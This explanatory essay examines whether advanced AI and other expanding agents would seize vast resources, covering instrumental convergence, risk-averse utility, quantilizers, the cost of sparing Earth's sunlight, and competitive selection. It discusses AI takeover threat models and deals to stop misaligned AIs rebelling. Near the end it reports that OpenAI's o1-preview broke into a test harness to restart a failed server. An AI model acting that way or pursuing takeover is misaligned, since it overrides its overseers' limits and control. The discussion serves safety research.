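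Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy. Its most urgent goal takes 10 units to satisfy, and its second can always be satisfied a little better with more. The agent spends 10 units on the first goal and 90 on the second, and if it finds another 100 units, it spends them all on the second. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI with many complicated goals would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy better with more resources, even if a single nuclear power plant could satisfy most of the others.

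A complicated set of goals may also include reasons for restraint. If the same agent cares slightly about a forest, it will clear the forest only if it values what the wood's energy adds to its second wish more than it values the forest. More varied goals make such a concern more likely, just as they make a wish that is never satisfied more likely. Whether the forest survives then depends on how strong each concern is once the agent already has a great deal of energy. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. The comparison shows that a weak concern can lose, but people who clear a chimpanzee's forest are often short of land or money, so the wood is worth more to them than it would be to an agent with a star's energy.

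Another argument is that even an agent with a simple goal can never be quite sure it has succeeded, so it could always use more resources to raise the probability. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red, and could spend extra energy making sure the car really is red. Bostrom had made the same point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps testing them, but he added a condition. The agent would keep acquiring resources for more tests "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

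A very small downside can be enough to stop an agent from endlessly checking its work. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips it has made, and each round of testing and repair halves that chance but carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruining them. The first round reduces the chance of failure by half a percentage point and is clearly worthwhile. After 13 rounds, the remaining chance of failure is about 1.2 in a million. Another round would remove about 0.6 in a million and add 1 in a million, so the agent should stop. A more capable agent could probably make its tests safer and so continue for longer. The argument leads to unlimited resource use only if the risks and other downsides of testing fall at least as fast as the benefits, which is not guaranteed.

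The last argument concerns defence. An agent that wants its car to stay red forever has to consider anyone who might someday repaint it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that any lasting goal could justify gathering matter for defences against distant aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Unlike the argument from mixed goals, this one applies even if the agent wants only one small thing. But it requires a goal with no end date, so an agent that wants the car to be red only for a parade tomorrow would have little reason to build such defences. It also requires a threat likely enough to be worth preparing for.

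Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an agent that could be satisfied might need the resources of a whole solar system, and that if it started on Earth, it might make the planet uninhabitable while gathering them.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

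Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He assumes that we expect no outcome to please the agent more than any other, that its liking for an outcome is as likely to exceed our expectation by a given amount as to fall short by that amount, and that its attitudes to different outcomes are independent. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to want an asteroid mined as to want it left alone.

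When the agent has more acts to choose from, or makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds that it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. The last tendency fits the corridor example, where most goals favoured the door with more rooms behind it. But he finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

Gallow's result depends heavily on how desires are sampled. A random desire assigns an unrelated number to every detailed way the world could be, including how the agent got there, and few such desires resemble a goal that anyone would write down. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* instead defines a convergent strategy as one that serves most "compactly describable goals", such as making paperclips, making diamonds or keeping a button pressed. An agent with one of these goals places no value on leaving an asteroid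 untouched, so its attitude to the asteroid depends on whether the asteroid is useful. This is a good reason not to treat the even odds in Gallow's result as a forecast. However, "leave the asteroids as they are" is also a compact goal. Under either way of counting, the answer depends on which goals agents are likely to have. Gallow doubts that training would produce random ones, and thinks a system trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task.

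The costs of acquisition raise a related problem. Tarsney describes an agent that can stay in its present position or take a risk to reach a more powerful one. Suppose staying is worth u, the better position is worth w, and failure, which has probability p, is worth nothing. The gamble pays only if

p < 1 − u / w

An agent should accept a risk of up to 44 percent to get resources that would raise its expected success from 0.5 to 0.9, but no more than 0.09 percent to get resources that would raise it from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent that is already very likely to succeed should therefore take more resources only if it can do so very safely.

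Defenders of the argument reply that acquiring resources would be easy and safe for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. That seems right for drawbacks such as lost time or a spoiled landscape, but less so for the risk of failure, which greater capability can reduce for almost any goal. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an agent might gain safety by taking over, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that killing humanity would gain an AI perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight preference about human survival could determine whether it did so.

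### Do trained systems maximize anything?

All of these formal results concern agents that maximize, and it is uncertain how well that describes trained systems. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expect their main conclusions to generalize. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can't show when an agent with limited computing power would start to strip a region of its resources, but they expect it would do so if it were capable enough to find a way.

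Omohundro expected maximizers because, he argued, inconsistent agents lose resources. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind. Even if they succeed, they require an agent's preferences to be consistent but don't require it to care about the whole world. A system whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it, using the computer it was given, could be consistent and have no reason to seek a second computer. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and he argues that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous conclusions.

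People may nevertheless build agents to which the argument applies. Tarsney expects AI systems to become more agentic because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. Companies have reason to give such systems long, open-ended tasks. An instruction to earn as much money as possible is much closer to the assumptions of these models than an instruction to answer a question, and a system would need resources to follow it even imperfectly.

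### What comes from intelligence and what from the goal

If orthogonality holds, we can't predict from an agent's intelligence alone how many resources it will use, because equally intelligent agents could want very different amounts. Intelligence helps almost any agent find resources, think of uses for them and lower the risks of taking them, but whether those uses are worth anything to the agent depends on its goal.

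Suppose two equally capable agents learn to make a paperclip from half a gram of steel instead of a gram. One wants as many paperclips as possible, so its goal is linear in resources, meaning that twice the steel allows twice the value. It still takes all the steel it can reach, and because each gram now makes two paperclips, it has reason to mine deposits that weren't worth the effort before. The other wants 32 paperclips and has no use for further checks or defences, so the steel it needs falls from 32 grams to 16.

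## Goals that can be satisfied, and the cost of sparing a part

Many goals fall between wanting 32 paperclips and wanting as many as possible. More resources always help achieve them, but each addition helps less than the one before. How quickly the benefit shrinks determines how much an agent will risk or give up to get more.

Let w be the amount of resources an agent has. If its goal is linear, the value it gets is w. If the goal is logarithmic, the value is log₁₀ w, so every tenfold increase in resources adds 1. If the goal is bounded, the value can't exceed some limit. For example, w / (1 + w) approaches 1 but never reaches it. Going from one unit to a million multiplies the linear agent's value by a million, raises the logarithmic agent's value from 0 to 6, and slightly less than doubles the bounded agent's value, from 0.5 to 0.999999.

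Suppose each agent can take a gamble that multiplies its resources by a million if it succeeds and cuts them to a tenth if it fails. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which each agent should take the gamble.

| Goal | Starting with 1 unit | Starting with 99 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Logarithmic | 14% | 14% |
| Bounded | 45% | 89% |

The bounded agent becomes more cautious as it gets richer, because it has less left to gain. But it never runs out of uses for resources. When it has a million units, one more is worth about a trillionth to it, and it will take it unless something else it cares about is worth more.

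These goals also lead to different elasticities of demand. Suppose the agent must give up a fixed amount of something else it values, such as effort or wild land, for each unit of a resource it uses. The logarithmic agent has an elasticity of 1, so its resource use stays the same however efficient it becomes. The bounded agent's elasticity settles near 0.5 once it has plenty, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency then cuts its resource use to about a tenth. The linear agent takes everything within reach as soon as a unit is worth more to it than what it gives up. More generally, if elasticity is constant, the total value of endless consumption is finite when the elasticity is below 1 and infinite otherwise. The economic condition for backfire is therefore closely related to the philosophical question of whether a goal has a ceiling.

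### Paying an agent not to take more

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have diminishing returns to resources in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. They recommend the utility function

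u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth in dollars and α measures how averse the system is to risk. With α = 0.01, the $40 is worth 0.330 to a system that starts with nothing, and the gamble is worth 0.316. A system with this function makes the same choice however rich it is. A logarithmic agent would take the $40 only if it had less than $80 to begin with, and would otherwise gamble.

Their aim is to make it cheap to keep an AI with the wrong goals from rebelling. Imagine an AI that wants paperclips and gives itself a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If its goal is linear, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. If it is risk-averse, they can offer much less. Let p be the chance it gives to a successful takeover and q the chance it gives to people paying what they promised. If failure in either case leaves it with nothing, the payment must exceed

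(1 / α) × ln(q / (q − p))

If p is 50 percent, q is 51 percent and α is 0.01, a payment of about $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill still consider cheap for the work of a superintelligence.

Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem. If α were ten times larger, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. A cautious system might also decide that the safest way to protect the little it had was to control its surroundings. Critics have questioned whether an attitude learned from small bets would carry over to a choice about the whole world. One of the researchers who made the proposal has reported that small language models carried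 the attitude over from low to high stakes well, but far from perfectly. Some critics would prefer AIs that gamble on a takeover early, while they are likely to fail, because a failed attempt would warn people more clearly than a deal would.

A more basic weakness of the proposal as a way of limiting resource use is that it makes an agent avoid gambles but not safe gains. With α at 0.01, an AI with $800 already has all but 0.03 percent of the value that resources could give it, so it would refuse any takeover with a risk of failure above 0.03 percent. It would still take the rest of the universe if it could do so without risk, and greater capability tends to reduce the risk. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that deals may not hold back extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals earlier, with systems that are less sure of success and could help align later ones.

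### Satisficers and quantilizers

An agent could also stop caring once it reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An agent that does this has no motive to keep using more resources, but it won't necessarily be economical. A satisficer that wants 32 paperclips can buy a box of them and stop. However, it has no reason to prefer the box to a plan that covers a continent in factories, provided both plans yield 32 paperclips.

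Yudkowsky objects that a satisficer may build a maximizer. A new AI that pursued the same goal without limit would also achieve a good enough result, and creating it might be less work than doing the job directly. Whether a satisficer would do this depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. One that picks the plan requiring the least effort would probably buy the box of paperclips. The objection is stronger for ambitious tasks. If the task were to cure a disease that no researcher had been able to cure, building a powerful optimizer might be the easiest plan that worked.

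The risk from a satisficer also grows over time. Suppose it picks at random among acceptable plans, and one in a million of them creates a maximizer. If it makes 1,000 choices a day, it has about a 31 percent chance of creating one within a year. A maximizer would have no reason to turn itself back into a satisficer, so a single such choice could be permanent.

The objection does not apply to every limited goal. An agent whose goal penalized all resource use, including by anything it built, would reject the maximizer. But its designers would have to define that penalty well enough that a very capable agent couldn't get around it.

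Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method in 2015 that doesn't require designers to list every cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of possible actions, such as the plans people might come up with. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as one that ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

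With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer can be at most 100 times as likely to choose a given plan as the base distribution is. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q

A quantilizer limits average resource use in the same way. If people's plans for a task use one megawatt-hour on average, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent will use no more than 100 on average, even if nobody told it that energy matters. If one human plan in a million would create a maximizer, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to mention some possible failures but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

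The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If people's plans for a task would work once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent would succeed at most once in ten million. A smaller q could raise its chances, but would loosen the limit on expected harm by the same factor. Repeated quantilizing also weakens the limit. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth, the expected harm could be up to ten billion times that of the base distribution. Quantilizers therefore protect well mainly on tasks that people have a reasonable chance of doing themselves.

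### How much would a wise agent want?

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a wise agent would choose to use resources selectively. It measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future has half the value of the best achievable one if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between that best future and human extinction. The paper calls a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best.

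On moral views that treat value as linear in resources, a mostly-great future has to use almost all of them. By Forethought's count, our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, unless the other galaxies were also put to very good use. The resources would also have to be used in nearly the best way, because Forethought expects the best uses to be far more valuable than typical ones.

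Linear views also favour extreme gambles. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people who live on an unspoiled Earth, or beyond it if they choose. If this society stays within the solar system, then on a linear view a guarantee of this utopia is worse than a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Forethought admits that such views can seem fanatical, which is one reason to think value has a ceiling.

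Someone who thinks value has a ceiling may still want vast resources, though. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, distant civilizations included, anything humanity does will move the total only a little way along the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose the value of the universe is w / (1 + w), where w is the amount of good things in it. If w is already 1 and humanity could add at most a billionth, adding half of that brings half the benefit, to within about one part in a billion. Someone with this view would want the second ten billion galaxies almost exactly as much as the first.

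A view can be satisfied with less only if its ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for us to get close to it. Forethought finds that even these views can be hard to satisfy. Suppose the common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and the view adds up good and bad things separately, with a similar ceiling on each. A civilization spread across all 10²² reachable stars would then lose more than half its value if one star system's worth of resources went to bad ends. Only low-ceiling views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling are easy to satisfy. Oddly, they imply that a future in which happy galaxies exactly balance a million galaxies of misery would be no better than extinction, but that adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

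A goal can be hard to satisfy, however, without needing many resources. On a low-ceiling view that counts bad things separately, one good solar system already achieves most of the possible good. Settling each further system adds less good but a similar risk that something will go terribly wrong, and by the ten-billionth the added good is almost zero. Such a view gives us a strong reason to leave most of space alone.

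Forethought mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused views that favour leaving resources untouched more directly. On these views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an "eternal nature preserve". People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see such a preserve as an enormous waste. Wanting to leave resources untouched also doesn't always mean wanting little power over them, since someone who wanted the preserve might need to control a great deal of space to keep others out.

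Forethought considers easygoing views implausible. It argues that if we are unsure which moral view is right, the fairest ways of comparing them probably give more weight to views without a ceiling. That conclusion depends on finding a common scale for theories that disagree about what value is, and Forethought calls such comparisons "very thorny". Its argument is also about which futures are best, and someone can rank futures without believing we should always pursue the best one. For example, they might think a settled galaxy is better than an empty one but that it would be wrong to take the galaxy before others have had a say.

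### Does another copy add anything?

MacAskill has proposed a different reason for value to level off. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft based on work with Tarsney, MacAskill argues that there is a limit to how much value similar experiences can add in total, and that a varied future would be better than one filled with copies of the same life. Under the total view in population ethics, by contrast, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so the best use of resources is to find the life that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it as often as possible.

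In a simplified version of the theory, x units of wellbeing in experiences of one type have a value of x / (x + 1). Three units in a single type are worth 0.75, while one unit in each of three types is worth 1.5 in total (ignoring the effect that similar types have on one another). In the full theory, returns diminish more slowly at first. MacAskill writes in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that two copies of a blissful life are much better than one. Near-copies add little value only once there are very many of them.

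The amount of resources the view calls for depends on where the ceilings are. MacAskill suggests, as an example, that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to bring one type halfway to its ceiling, and trillions of trillions of types to come close to the overall ceiling. The lowest numbers that fit these descriptions are 10³⁶ copies of each of 10²⁴ types, or 10⁶⁰ experiences in total. If each experience lasted one second and needed about 20 watts, as a human brain does, together they would use as much energy as 1.7 × 10¹⁷ Suns produce in ten billion years. That is equivalent to about 330,000 galaxies, but only about one in 60,000 of the stars within reach. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the view could call for all the stars or for far fewer.

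The value of adding more here would also depend on what already exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, distant civilizations may have already brought every type close to its ceiling, and another galaxy of happy people here would then add almost nothing.

MacAskill thinks the best argument against the view concerns suffering. If suffering has a ceiling too, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering makes almost no difference. Adding a trillion more tortured lives could even make the world better, if one life of a new kind, barely worth living, were added with them. If suffering has no ceiling, the view avoids this result but leads to fanaticism about preventing suffering, however unlikely that suffering is. Thornley also objects that replacing the best life with a variety of slightly worse ones makes some people worse off and nobody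 better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who values nature or art for its own sake already accepts that a world can be better without being better for anyone. That answer will not persuade people who think only wellbeing matters, and people who don't think variety matters in itself have little reason to accept the view.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Even an agent that wants almost everything might leave a small part alone if that cost it very little. Yudkowsky has calculated what it would cost a superintelligence with a Dyson sphere to let sunlight through to Earth. Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and is d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun. The share of the Sun's light that falls on it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

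πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare that sunlight to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Likewise, a superintelligence that did not care about anything on Earth would have no reason to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight in a sphere of solar collectors around the Sun.

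People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight they need. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The law doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses once cars replaced them. To make a trade worthwhile, people would have to use the sunlight to produce something that the superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same light.

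Christiano argues that even a very slight preference for human survival could be decisive, but this doesn't establish how likely an AI is to have one. In a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he argues that humans would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. AI systems learn from human behaviour and may end up with many different preferences, so he sees little reason to be confident that they would care a million times less than we do. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, partly because of conflict during the takeover.

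Suppose concern means the share of its resources that an agent would give up to spare Earth. For an agent with only the Sun's output, a millionth would be about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth would be too little, unless the agent had the output of about 450 such stars.

An agent may not set aside resources for kindness, though, and may instead put each bit of energy to the use it values most. It will then spare Earth's sunlight only if it values doing so more than any other use of that light. The table gives the minimum value it must place on sparing the light for each of the three kinds of goal described above, assuming it has the Sun's whole output. One unit of resources is humanity's present power use.

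| Goal | How much the agent must value sparing Earth's sunlight | After a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9,100 times the value of one unit | 9.1 million times |
| Logarithmic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of a tenfold increase | the same |
| Bounded | 2 × 10⁻²³ of the most that resources could be worth | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Getting richer doesn't make it easier for the linear agent to spare Earth, because the energy falling on Earth would still make just as many paperclips. Becoming more efficient makes it harder, since the same energy would make more. For the bounded agent, wealth and efficiency both reduce the loss from sparing Earth. A small, fixed concern for Earth would therefore become more effective as a bounded agent grew more capable and less effective as a linear one did.

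An AI that spared Earth may also lose much more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Christiano accepts a rough estimate that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. For an agent that discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that delay would reduce the value of everything it hopes to gain by 0.4 percent. This fraction is about nine million times the share of the Sun's light that Earth receives. A patient agent would lose much less.

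Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would be the right kind. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences might also lead it to change the people it preserved, just as humans who want to protect nature might still edit out parasites that cause agony.

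Christiano answers that someone who is trying to help and sees that the help is unwelcome would normally try something else. He thinks an AI could avoid killing everyone without first working out what humanity would want after long reflection. This seems right for the narrower question of whether an agent would leave Earth alone, because respecting a refusal takes less understanding than designing a good society. But the agent would have to care about what people want. If it cared only about human happiness, or about having some humans around, it might have good reason to move them off the planet and use the planet's resources.

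Some participants in the debate suggest that an AI might also spare people to show any powerful aliens it met that it could be trusted, or because aliens might pay it for having kept humanity alive. If the AI puts the chance of meeting such paying aliens at one in a million, the payment would have to be worth at least 0.045 percent of the Sun's output to make up for the lost sunlight. Soares thinks an AI might prefer to store scans of human brains to sell, which would use far fewer resources than leaving a gap in the sphere.

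## Competition: why a few expanding agents might decide the total

Even if most capable agents have goals that are easy to satisfy, or are willing to leave planets alone, total resource use also depends on the others. If a few keep expanding, they may come to hold almost everything.

Imagine 1,000 agents that start with one unit of resources each. One adds 2 percent a year to its holdings and the other 999 never grow. If s is the expanding agent's share at the start and g its growth rate, the number of years until it holds half of everything is

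t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln(1 + g)

With s = 0.001 and g = 0.02, this gives 349 years for the expanding group to reach half the total. After 581 years it holds 99 percent, and the total in use is 100 times what it was at the start. The other agents have lost nothing, but their restraint now makes almost no difference to the total. If only one agent in a million expands, reaching half takes 698 years, just twice as long.

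This arithmetic holds only if there are unclaimed resources to expand into and the expanders' successors want to keep expanding. If 0.5 percent of the expanding group's holdings passed each year to successors who were content with what they had, the group's share would level off at about 75 percent, but total use would still grow by about 1.5 percent a year.

The spread of farming may be a historical example of this. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations were larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. On this account, competition made people use land more intensively whether or not they preferred to.

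### Racing for the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled how competition might affect a civilization spreading between the stars. In his model, colonists travel in "seeds" between "oases", such as stars with usable resources. Colonies are independent and have different values. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so whoever lands first gets them.

Each colony has to choose between saving and racing. If it stays longer at its oasis, it can build up more resources and launch more seeds, but it also falls behind colonies that leave earlier. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

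G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has built up, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose making a seed takes one unit of resources and one seed in 100 survives. A colony that waits until it has 200 units will found two new colonies on average. One that leaves with 100 units will found only one, but its descendants gain a little time in every generation and eventually pull ahead. Any lineage that is still multiplying at the front could move faster by saving less. In the long run, the colonists at the front will be those who only just replace themselves (G equal to 1) and put everything they gather into moving on.

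Colonists racing to expand sometimes do better by waiting. If seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, colonists at the front wait until growth at their oasis starts to slow before they launch. They also have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave of colonization, and they put far more resources into sturdier seeds. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, a seed that faces half the risk is worth up to a million times the resources.

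Hanson's colonists leave a great deal unused. They don't stop for resources that support only slow growth, and collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. Hanson compares the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Fierce competition therefore need not end with agents transforming everything within reach. But Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of colonists might follow and use what remains. He did not model those waves in detail.

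These results follow from the model's assumptions, which nobody can yet test. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Settlers who could cross very long distances in one trip would need few generations, so the founders' preferences might influence the outcome more.

### Is there a law of maximum power?

The biophysicist Alfred Lotka made a version of the selection argument in 1922, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*. He reasoned that organisms compete for available energy, and that those best at capturing it and directing it towards survival will increase in number. If some energy is still unused, organisms that can use it will spread, and the total flow of energy through living things will rise. He concluded that natural selection tends to maximize this flow within the system's constraints.

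In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt writes that the principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Lotka was more careful. Selection can only work on the organisms that exist, so evolution will raise the flow only if suitable new types appear, which he thought probable but had not proved. He also admitted that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" was still to be established. Until someone specifies the constraints, the principle is consistent with almost any outcome.

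The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton made the idea more specific in 1955. As Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, recount, they argued that systems under competition settle at the efficiency that gives the most useful power, meaning useful energy per unit of time. A slow process wastes little but also delivers little per hour. For a battery driving an electrical load, useful power is proportional to

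η × (1 − η)

where η is the efficiency. It peaks at an efficiency of 50 percent, and at 90 percent it is only 36 percent of the peak. Odum inferred that societies that economized on fossil fuels would be overtaken by those that burned them faster, at least while fuel was abundant. If he was right, competition can favour waste.

The trade-off between speed and efficiency can be derived for simple machines, and ecologists have observed something similar in nature. In the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico, Nancy Harris and colleagues found that trees gained the most energy, after subtracting what they used, at middle elevations. But heat makes the trees use more energy lower down, and cloud reduces photosynthesis higher up, so the pattern doesn't show that competition maximizes power. Odum himself said the maximum power principle was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly. It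 is still a conjecture as a general law for ecosystems and societies. Later users also changed what it measures. *What did Lotka really say?* stresses that Lotka meant available energy, the part that can do work.

In *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) defend a still broader law, that any system driven by an energy source takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. This roughly means turning usable energy into waste heat as quickly as possible. They filled pairs of vials with silver flakes in alcohol and connected each pair to one power supply with limited current. The voltage can make the flakes link up into a conducting chain. In 14 of 15 runs, one vial ended up with nearly all the current, because the first chain to form lowered the voltage across both vials and left too little to form a second. At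 300 volts, the highest they tried with paired vials, both vials formed chains.

Winner-takes-all competition has been regularly observed in these circuits. But Han and colleagues also claim that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for a long-lived technological civilization. They project that humanity's power use will match the sunlight reaching Earth around 2600, the Sun's whole output around 4100 and the galaxy's around 5600.

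This extension is a conjecture. The dates come from continuing a curve of 1.5 percent annual growth, so they would be the same even if the law were false. Han and colleagues also recognize that the law risks being circular, since anyone can call the observed rate the maximum and adjust the constraints to fit. They avoid this in the circuit by calculating the maximum beforehand, but nobody knows how to do that for a civilization. The law also does not follow from Lotka's argument. Hall and McWhirter object that selection rewards energy an organism can use to survive and reproduce, and that the entropy is incidental.

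### Is one exception enough?

Wright and colleagues use the selection argument against the idea that we haven't met alien civilizations because they show restraint. They call this idea a "monocultural fallacy", drawing on an argument Michael Hart made in 1975. Hart argued that the inhabitants of a planet might have had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and the same might happen in any other civilization. If 1,000 civilizations each had an independent 99 percent chance of staying at home forever, the chance that all of them did so would be about 1 in 23,000.

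The argument depends heavily on the agents being independent. If the same obstacle keeps all of them at home, such as travel not being worth the resources it takes, there could easily be no exceptions. Wright and colleagues doubt that a shared culture could have this effect, because messages between stars take years or millennia and societies change in the meantime. They note that most Europeans before the 15th century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but a small group was enough to do it. Faster-than-light communication could keep a galaxy's culture uniform, but they consider it reasonable to assume that such communication is impossible.

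A civilization could also spread widely without using much energy. By Wright and colleagues' reasoning, it could fill the galaxy even if its colonies stopped growing, as long as each launched a ship every 10,000 years. A hundred billion colonies that each used as much power as humanity does now would together use about half a percent of the Sun's output. The argument gives some reason to expect that somebody will expand, but much less to expect that they will use most of a galaxy's starlight.

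### Replacing the unambitious AI

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about AI companies. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped building AI systems, a competitor would continue. Systems with such modest goals may be possible, but he thinks companies will keep replacing them with more profitable ones that work harder.

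He gives an example from a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model then found a way into the software running the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer.

That is persistence at a task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. A system that worked tirelessly on a disease and stopped once it had a cure could be very profitable, and customers who paid for its computing would prefer it to use less. The market selects for resource use only where more resources bring in more money. But some customers will want systems that use more resources to make more money, such as one told to earn as much as it can, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only a few such systems. He thinks an international treaty could halt the process but that ordinary AI development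 won't.

### What could stop or redirect selection?

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. If such a future is unavoidable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that they are all missing. If each has an even chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are, that probability is 12.5 percent. Such a future would leave little room for restraint that put anyone at a disadvantage, though it wouldn't necessarily use the most resources.

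A single authority could forbid expansion and punish anyone who tried it. Hanson (2008) likewise thinks that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or disturb them little depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. But the authority would have to last, keep the same aims and reach everyone it governed. A world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could keep a society's values fixed, since they need not age and people could reset them if their goals drifted. If every colony brought such systems to enforce the rules, none would have to wait years for orders from another star, but mistakes in the rules would be very hard to correct.

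Enforceable property rights would remove the reason to race, because someone who couldn't lose a star to a rival could wait for better technology or leave the star alone. Hanson assumed there would be no such rights because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce them against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. An enforcer would have to be able to reach trespassers, or at least punish them later. Even enforceable rights wouldn't limit total use by themselves, because owners may use everything they own. In the example of the 1,000 agents, rights would hold the expanding agent back only if the unclaimed resources instead belonged to others who refused to sell.

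People can ignore their competitors when defence is easy. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Better navigation ended that protection, and any lasting defence would have to withstand every later change in weapons and transport. Defence also protects only what people already hold. Nobody attacked the 999 contented agents, yet they ended up with 1 percent of the total. A group that wanted to keep a region wild might have to compete hard for it first and turn to its own aims once the region was secure.

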